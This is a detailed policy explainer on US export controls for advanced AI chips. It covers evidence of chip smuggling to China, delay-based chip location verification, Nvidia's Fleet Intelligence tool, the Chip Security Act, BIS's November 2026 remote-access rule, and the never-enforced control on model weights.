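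The Malaysian trade gap is probably a better check, because it doesn't depend on anyone being caught. If the unexplained $3.2 billion was all for H100 servers at Lui's price, it would have paid for about 91,000 chips from one country. It's impossible to know how much of the money was for AI servers, but the figure makes a total well above the number of chips in the court cases more believable.

### Whether smuggled chips are useful

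Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* notes that Nvidia used to say there was no evidence of chip diversion. The company now points to its work with law enforcement. After Lui's arrest, it called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically". Nvidia has also argued that data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products.

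The technical argument has some merit, because a large training run can stop when one chip fails, and an owner who can't use the manufacturer's warranty has to find spare parts and engineers elsewhere. Chinese buyers seem to take this into account. According to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, industry insiders said the B200 was popular partly because it is easier to maintain than Nvidia's more complex Grace Blackwell systems. However, one distributor claimed to have sold ten Grace Blackwell racks as well.

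Independent repairers can replace some, but not all, of Nvidia's support, so a buyer whose chip breaks may still be able to get it repaired. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and one said it repaired up to 500 a month.

The economic argument is weaker. Epoch lists one deal in which servers that the manufacturer priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which servers priced at $180 million sold for $230 million. Companies probably wouldn't keep paying such prices for chips they couldn't run. They also have few good alternatives. Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025 that the best banned chip was two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one, and that Chinese chips had trained only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China.

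The legal risk falls mainly on brokers and exporters outside China. Inside China, selling the chips isn't illegal, according to Epoch.

In February 2026 a US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which the United States had not allowed it to buy. A March letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026) repeats the claim and says the chips were probably in a data centre in one of China's autonomous regions. If the claim is true, it is the most direct evidence that smuggled chips work, because DeepSeek kept a large group of them running well enough to train a competitive model. But the official's evidence isn't public, and the letter only passes on a Reuters report in support of a bill by its two signatories.

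DeepSeek trained its earlier models V3 and R1, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on H800s that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023, so those models don't settle the question. Its founder said in September 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that smuggling had not yet given it all the chips it wanted.

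## Checking where a chip is after it has been sold

BIS has few inspectors abroad, and replicas allegedly fooled one manufacturer's audit. A cheaper way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a computer in a known place and time the reply, which gives the chip's maximum distance from that computer. Nvidia already offers software that helps locate its chips. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law requiring some kind of check on AI chips sent abroad.

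### How a delay becomes a distance

The method is called delay-based location verification. It resembles earlier work on locating computers over the internet even when their owners want to cheat, which Abdou and van Oorschot (2019) summarise. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed it for AI chips. The check has four steps:

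1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware. Only someone with the key can produce the signature, but the server can check it without having the key.
3. The server confirms from the signature which chip replied, and records how long the reply took.
4. The server works out the greatest distance from which a reply could have arrived in that time.

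Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. And because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, the time sets a firm limit. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300, or about 17 milliseconds.

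Signals in optical fibre travel slower than light in a vacuum, covering about 200 km per millisecond, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. A reply from Shenzhen would therefore take at least 26 milliseconds, and longer if the cable took a detour. A careful system still uses the full speed of light to calculate how far away the chip could be. This makes the limit wider than it needs to be, but the chip can't be outside it.

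A circle of 750 km around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. The reply shows that the chip isn't in China, but not which country it is in. Several landmark servers can narrow down the location, since the chip must be inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine such measurements into a likely position.

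The method is harder to use close to China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese province of Fujian, so a server in Taipei would need a reply within about 1.2 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is on the mainland. Even a short delay inside the data centre could make the reply too late.

### What the method needs, and where it fails

The landmark servers have to be near the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that developing the firmware, the software built into the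 chip, would cost less than $1 million. The highest annual figure for the servers would buy about 350 H100s at the price in the Lui case.

Estimates of how long it would take vary more. IAPS has suggested it could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. Much depends on whether existing chips are secure enough. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, points to Nvidia documents showing that the necessary key is already inside the processor. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s using rented Google servers. That makes the shorter estimates plausible for a first version, but the demonstration didn't test the system against a determined smuggler.

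A slow reply increases the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, but can't make the chip look closer than it is. If the reply takes about 135 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere on Earth. AI Frontiers points out that regulators could treat such an imprecise result as a sign of tampering. But a poor connection or a distant server has the same effect, so an honest customer could look suspicious.

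Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who manipulates the network could also make a chip seem to be in a different place. This mainly threatens systems that estimate a position from typical internet speeds. Systems that rely on the maximum speed a signal can travel are less exposed, because no connection could carry a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in 5 milliseconds. They still need secure landmark servers and keys, because someone who controls a server can falsify its measurements.

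Anyone with a copy of a chip's key could answer in its place from somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that people with physical access to a chip, which smugglers have, might be able to extract its key. Petrie says the key is very small and hard to extract. Each chip also has its own key, so supplying a large data centre would mean extracting thousands. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of the chips in small tests, but those tests don't show how well it would work with hundreds of thousands.

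The biggest gap is that the method can locate a chip only while it is connected to the internet. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can't locate chips during shipping or storage, when smugglers often divert them. A data centre in China could also keep its chips offline, since training a model doesn't require an outside connection.

A chip may fail to reply because it is broken or still in a warehouse, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling. It is useful only if the owner then has to explain where the chip is. Under such a rule, Megaspeed would have had to account for its 50,000 or so missing chips as soon as they were due to come online. The rule could also produce many false alarms. If it covered a million chips and 1 percent failed to reply, someone would have to look into 10,000 chips.

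### Satellites, inspections and paperwork

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, can be accurate to within a few metres outdoors, but the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake, because an ordinary receiver can't verify that a signal came from a satellite.

Inspectors can find chips that are switched off or still in boxes. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly, and would keep them mainly for high-risk exports. They also advise inspectors to confirm who is showing them around, because one defendant in the Super Micro indictment allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. Video inspections cost less, but a data centre could show staged or AI-generated footage.

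Another suggestion is to pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. A fairly small sample would be enough to catch large-scale diversion. If 1,000 of a company's 10,000 chips were missing, asking for 22 would give about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 300 were missing, the same chance would require asking for about 76. Data centres already replace failed chips, so removing a few more shouldn't disrupt them much. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

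Inventory reports cost even less and cover chips that haven't been installed yet, but they depend on owners being honest. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks would work mainly against less sophisticated smugglers. Inspectors still need a record of which chips should be at a site to tell which are missing.

These methods work better together. The replicas in the Super Micro case were not working chips, so they could not have signed a landmark server's challenge. An inspector can find a chip that can't answer a challenge because it is offline in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using the delay check continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

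### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that was optional for customers at first, in December 2025. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), it became generally available in May 2026 as a free tool for monitoring large groups of chips, spotting faults and checking that the hardware and software were intact.

The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data about the chips but does not control them, and it sends the data to an online service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses this data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites.

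TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the tool works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that its cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine covers only the last two. The H100s and H200s in several US smuggling cases are Hopper chips.

A voluntary tool was unlikely to catch smugglers, because they could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person. But Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for customers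 who don't comply.

Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. The new requirement also applies only to cloud companies, but some alleged smugglers have posed as other kinds of business, such as a property company in the Florida case.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the House version days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

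The text of the Chip Security Act approved in March tells the Commerce Secretary to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, as far as practicable, whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the department could choose inspections instead of signals from the chip. The original bill was narrower and required location verification. The bill is often described as a requirement to track chips. For example, Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, write that it would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors.

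The requirement would apply whenever someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would be subject to it only if they moved again. After a reasonable time to check for faults, companies would also have to tell BIS if a mechanism had failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or if there was evidence of tampering. This would let BIS follow up on missing replies.

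*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the March text with the original and finds that most deadlines are longer. It is a blog post by a critic who says she has no legal experience.

| Requirement | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
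| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Use of stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the March text became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030, if at all. Rehman also objects that the text mentions only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce could still order surprise visits, but the text doesn't require them. The bill also gives Commerce the option of keeping a register of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

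By early December 2026 the Act had not become law. Its supporters had added it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version contained all three. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that the version the House passed had no comparable provisions.

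On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the three bills in the final package. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, his was the last approval negotiators needed. Her unnamed sources said the bills had changed very little, but Congress had not yet published the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and President Trump had to sign it. He had not endorsed the Chip Security Act by mid-November, although his administration was discussing the three bills with lawmakers.

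The Act has a good chance of passing because it is part of the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill removed during that year's negotiations over the defence bill, but this time the measures stayed in.

### The case for the Act, and the chipmakers' objections

Supporters' main argument is that BIS can't enforce the controls if it doesn't know where chips go. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that Moolenaar presented the Act as a response to the House China committee's findings about DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips. FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, endorsed the Act the day before the committee vote.

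Some supporters also think better checks could lead to looser rules. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, argued that they could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. If BIS could confirm that chips had stayed in Malaysia, for example, it would have less reason to refuse a licence. But better checks would not oblige BIS to relax its rules. Its November 2026 rule made shipments to Malaysia harder a few days before Nvidia made its location tool compulsory for neoclouds there.

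The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's own representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia now requires some customers to use a location tool, so the industry can no longer easily claim that basic checks are infeasible, though it can still argue that nobody has tested them against smugglers on a large scale.

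Industry groups called the original tracking requirements "burdensome" in a July 2025 letter and asked for a technical review before Congress passed anything. The low cost estimates for servers and firmware partly address this concern, but they exclude the work of dealing with failed checks and come from researchers who favour the idea. International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a base in Malaysia, worries that its honest customers already face too many checks, although it says it would gladly use Nvidia's tool if that helped them get chips.

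The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to cost BIS $12 million through 2031, for ten extra employees. It also says the cost to private companies would stay below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only companies that don't need a licence and would have to answer requests for information. The office doesn't count the cost of conditions attached to a licence, so it didn't estimate what the security mechanisms would cost Nvidia or its customers.

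Critics also fear that the mechanisms would create security holes, and they compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan to give officials access to encrypted communications. The comparison is weak for a basic delay check, which doesn't need to read a customer's data and gives only a rough location. But any new way of communicating with a chip could contain errors that attackers might exploit, and mechanisms with more functions are harder to secure.

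Nvidia worries that foreign buyers won't trust chips that report to the United States and will turn to Huawei. Beijing seemed to encourage that shift when it questioned Nvidia over the H20. The risk is limited for now because Huawei's chips are less powerful and harder to get in large numbers. Nvidia also seems willing to accept some of the risk, since it has imposed location checks on foreign neoclouds before any law required them. Governments and large companies outside China may be less willing to accept location checks, especially if they think the United States could do more than locate their chips.

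### Whether locating a chip leads to shutting it down

A delay check doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off. The chip signs a number and keeps working. Transformer notes that the Act as introduced didn't require a "kill switch", and Nvidia argues that chips shouldn't have one.

Some researchers see location checks as a first step towards stronger controls. The 2024 IAPS report suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock chips found in restricted places. A related idea is geofencing, in which a chip would limit or stop its own work outside an approved area. This would restrict a smuggled chip without an inspection, but a wrong location reading could shut down a lawful customer's data centre, and an attacker who took over the system might be able to shut it down deliberately.

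More ambitious designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would put a secure processor beside the AI chip to enforce rules about what the chip may do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to such a system would take less than a year, but argues that a strong FlexHEG would make them unnecessary, because officials could control the chip wherever it was. A strong FlexHEG would also make foreign buyers much more dependent on whoever controlled the rules.

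Engineers can keep location checks separate from the ability to disable a chip, but buyers have less assurance that Congress will. The Act would have Commerce study stronger mechanisms and does not rule out ones that disable chips. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Under such a law, a chip that reached China could lose its permission to operate, but so could a chip owned by a lawful buyer whose government was in a dispute with the United States.

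## Renting controlled chips in foreign data centres

A chip would pass a location check if it stayed in the Malaysian data centre where its owner declared it, even if a company in Beijing used it every day over the internet. Using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access. Chinese companies have used remote access to train AI models on chips they could not import, and until November 2026 US law did little to stop them.

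### Why renting was lawful

Long before the AI chip controls, BIS advised that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR because the servers don't move. It first took this view in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A Chinese company could not lawfully buy controlled chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, because the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers applies worldwide. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company that bought the chips seemed free to rent them to anyone.

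The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. Its unnamed sources said the practice had grown since the United States restricted the H20 that April. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. It says smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but questions why anyone would bother smuggling them when renting appeared to be legal.

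Renting has drawbacks. A foreign owner can end the contract, and Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad. A company that wants to train a model on its Chinese customers' records may still need chips inside China.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS put *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on public display on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main addition to the EAR, section 744.24, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives or will give access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

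Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the controlled chips in question added together. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore stay under the limit with up to 757 H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP. For the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the maximum is about 333 chips.

This is too few for the largest models. Training the 500-billion-parameter model described at the start would take 757 H100s almost five years. But DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which process data as fast as H100s. At that rate, 757 chips would finish in about five months. The threshold slows the training of frontier models but leaves a Chinese company enough rented computing power to train a useful model.

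It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one part of the rule's introduction and to "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of three Chinese companies, but if it applies to the total, renting that many to each of two would exceed it.

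Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as sites connected, physically or digitally, so that they work as a single pool of computing power. An operator can't avoid the limit by putting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings.

The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says this includes renting chips to a customer from an unrestricted country if the customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. For example, a supplier needs a licence to send 2,000 H100s if it has reason to know that a Singaporean start-up will rent them to build a model for a Chinese bank. Read literally, the wording might even cover a European developer that sells a finished model to a Chinese client.

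A data centre that has no restricted customers when it buys the chips may take one on a year later. Its owner or operator then has to get a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier shipping without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

### The exemption for recommender systems

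No licence is needed for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a website shows each user. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, the rule could have disrupted ordinary online shops and social media services with Chinese owners, including some of Alibaba's and ByteDance's main businesses.

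The definition covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and a company relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says the definition excludes systems that incorporate generative models, which produce text or images. This exclusion could become a serious restriction as companies start building such models into their recommenders.

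The harder problem is that the same chips can serve video recommendations and train language models. A company could report using 2,000 H100s for recommendations, then train a language model on them at night. That would break the rule, but the data centre's owner might not notice, because owners that respect their customers' privacy don't examine what their programs do.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

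A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. Shipments already on their way had a separate 30-day grace period.

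Some operators may have broken the law before the rule existed, at least in BIS's view. As it now reads the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers, a data centre was already covered if such a company rented more than half of its computing power. That test and the new threshold can give different answers:

- A small data centre has 200 H100s and rents 150 to a Chinese company. It is far below 12 million aggregate TPP, but the Chinese company is the main user, so the older rule applies as BIS now reads it.
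- A large one has 10,000 H100s and rents 2,000 to the same company. The customer uses only a fifth of the site, but its share is over the new threshold.

BIS's account of the older rule is hard to reconcile with its own behaviour. Its advice since 2009 had suggested the opposite, and the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) also told genuine data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". A company that relied on the earlier advice now has to choose between reporting itself for something it believed was legal and hoping that BIS doesn't pursue it.

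### Licences for five countries, and the terms for the Emirates

The rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. It also covers transfers within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, so an American cloud company can bring H100s into Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor can't. In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, and give the destination, product, TPP, quantity and date.

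American companies get no such exception from section 744.24. If a US-owned data centre in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance, the chips need a licence just as they would in a Singaporean company's data centre. American companies' advantage is in getting the chips, and it could be large if BIS is slow to decide other buyers' applications.

The United Arab Emirates has different terms. Holland & Knight reports that chips going there need a licence unless everyone in the transaction is on a list of approved entities. Exports to the country already needed licences, so the exception may matter more than the requirement.

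### New duties for chip factories

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and have a foreign chip factory, or foundry, make them. The rule therefore places stricter duties on foundries and on the packagers that enclose and test the finished chips.

The factory or an approved packager can vouch for a finished chip's technical characteristics to overcome the 2025 presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled. For designers from China and other restricted destinations, including the five new ones, the November rule generally allows this only if the US government has approved or authorised the designer. Factories must check where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

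Transferring an advanced data-centre chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised now also requires a licence, whatever the destination. This affects some US partners. Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

### Whether a supplier can know who uses the chips

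Several companies may stand between a chip and its user. For example, a server maker might sell to a data-centre owner, which leases machines to a cloud company, which rents time on them to a start-up whose real customer is in Shenzhen. The server maker may have a contract only with the data-centre owner. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give suppliers the information they now need about their customers' customers.

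The rule requires a supplier to get information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether people or companies from Macau or a D:5 country own or control any of those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the data centre won't provide this, the law will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review and Jones Day more cautiously describe a refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve. On either reading, a supplier that ships without the information takes a serious risk.

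That should work well against operators who would rather not ask, but less well against customers who lie. Smugglers have already used shell companies to buy chips. A shell company that only rents them is harder to catch, because it needs no warehouse and ships no goods that customs officers could inspect. If it passes the data centre's checks, the data centre can honestly give its supplier a wrong answer.

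### Whether a customer can stay under the threshold by splitting its use

The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. It doesn't seem to apply to the total a customer rents from unrelated operators. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each provides about 11.1 million aggregate TPP, but the customer has 7,000 chips, nearly half the number needed in the training example at the start.

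A customer renting chips at several sites would struggle to use them all to train one large model, because connecting the sites closely enough could make them linked data centres. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says that digital links count, so a cloud service spread over many sites can still come under the rule. But the customer might connect the sites itself without telling the operators, who would then not know that their sites were linked.

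Other work is much easier to split. A company can run copies of a finished model in ten places, or do a different experiment in each, without fast links between them. The rule will therefore probably restrict large training runs more than the everyday use of Chinese models, though BIS says it is worried about both.

Operators may start splitting their sites for lawful reasons too. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several data centres consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Separation could make the rule easier to enforce, because inspectors would have fewer machines to examine, but it could also help an operator keep each group just below the limit.

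### Whether BIS can check

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and compare their serial numbers, but that doesn't reveal who is using them. To find out, BIS would need customer contracts, payment records and logs of who connected to which machines. Private companies abroad hold most of these records, and local privacy law may restrict what an operator can hand over. BIS also has too few officers overseas to inspect many sites this way.

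The rule relies heavily on suppliers for routine supervision and requires them to keep records of the data centres' customer checks. BIS can ask a US exporter for these records much more easily than it can search a data centre in Johor. The records would show whether anyone asked the right questions, which is enough to punish a careless supplier, but they are weaker evidence of how the machines were used months later.

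BIS has strong leverage over operators that want more chips, because it can cut them off from new Nvidia hardware. A data centre that lost this supply would soon fall behind its competitors, so many operators will probably turn away large Chinese customers without waiting for an inspection. The threat matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs or expects to close in a few years.

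Host governments could fill part of the gap, as Singapore has offered to do. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would help less, because BIS also needs to know who the data centres' customers are.

### How the rule differs from the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, now repealed, would have limited computing power mainly by country, in three tiers:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen allies and partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could receive chips under a licence exception that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes.
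- **Most other countries.** Buyers in places such as Poland, India, Singapore and Malaysia could get small quantities without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could apply for a special status and get more.
- **Embargoed countries.** China and the other D:5 countries, along with Macau, remained almost entirely shut out.

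National limits would have worked even if nobody knew who a data centre's customers were. If Malaysia could import only so many chips, Chinese companies could rent no more than that number there. BIS could also have enforced the limits largely at the point of export, by adding up shipments. But the limits applied equally to a Polish university and a company that rented all its chips to ByteDance. US partners and the chip industry protested, according to Morrison Foerster.

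The November rule doesn't affect the Polish university unless its data centre serves large Chinese customers. It is better targeted than the older rule for most of the world, but it depends on customer information that BIS can't easily verify. The licence requirement for the five diversion-risk countries brings back part of the older rule's approach, but without a fixed national limit.

The Diffusion Rule would have restricted the renting of controlled chips partly through its control on model weights. The November rule has removed that control. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and put nothing comparable in its place for a year and a half.

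### Whether BIS has the authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. WilmerHale, however, says the control appears to expand BIS's power under the 2018 export control law, because it regulates a service that foreign companies provide as well as the export of chips. The firm also points out that BIS had supported a bill to change that law, apparently because BIS thought it needed the change.

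That bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl. WilmerHale still described it as a proposal on 18 November. Negotiators agreed in December to put three chip bills in the annual defence bill, but this isn't one of them. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

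BIS has a stronger case for new shipments, because it has long been able to require a licence based on how a buyer will use an item, and renting to a Chinese company is a use. Its case is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and has rented to the same customer ever since, because nothing has been exported or moved since then and the use hasn't changed. That may be why BIS uses the rule to threaten such companies with future export restrictions.

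The 2018 law exempts BIS from the usual statute on court review of government agencies, so a challenge would be difficult, but a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers. That argument would be much weaker if Congress passed the Act. Until then, the operator of a foreign data centre with a valuable Chinese contract has a reason to try it in court.

BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to present its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all. The terms may still change, because BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way linked sites are added together to be among the main subjects of those comments. Companies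 have to comply with the rule in the meantime.

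## Export controls on AI models

Export law fits AI models less easily than chips because a foreign customer can use a model while receiving only its answers. The United States has tried twice to apply it to models. BIS wrote a control on the weights of very large models in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use two models from the US developer Anthropic, and it lifted the restriction 18 days later.

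### The weights, the know-how and the running model

A government could try to control the file of weights, the technology for making it, or access to the running model.

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone with a copy can run the model indefinitely, without the developer's safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2025 that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

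The technology includes training methods, code and the engineers' experience. An engineer who moves to a foreign company can take much of it without copying a file. BIS focused on weights in 2025 because the basic designs of AI models and their supporting code are often public. A competitor can also find it much easier to work out a design than to train new weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. Businesses usually connect their software through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to the model automatically. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of the leading US closed models typically stay in the United States while people around the world use them.

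### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 500-billion-parameter model described at the start took 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the threshold. Its developer would have had to train it on about 33 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion to reach the threshold.

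A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to every application, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could have used an exception, but not for exports to arms-embargoed countries. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the control also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

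The rule exempted open-weight models, which nobody can contain once they are public. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed the threshold. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But each improvement in open-weight models would have narrowed the control. A developer could even have escaped it by publishing its model's weights, which would have made them available to terrorists and criminals as well.

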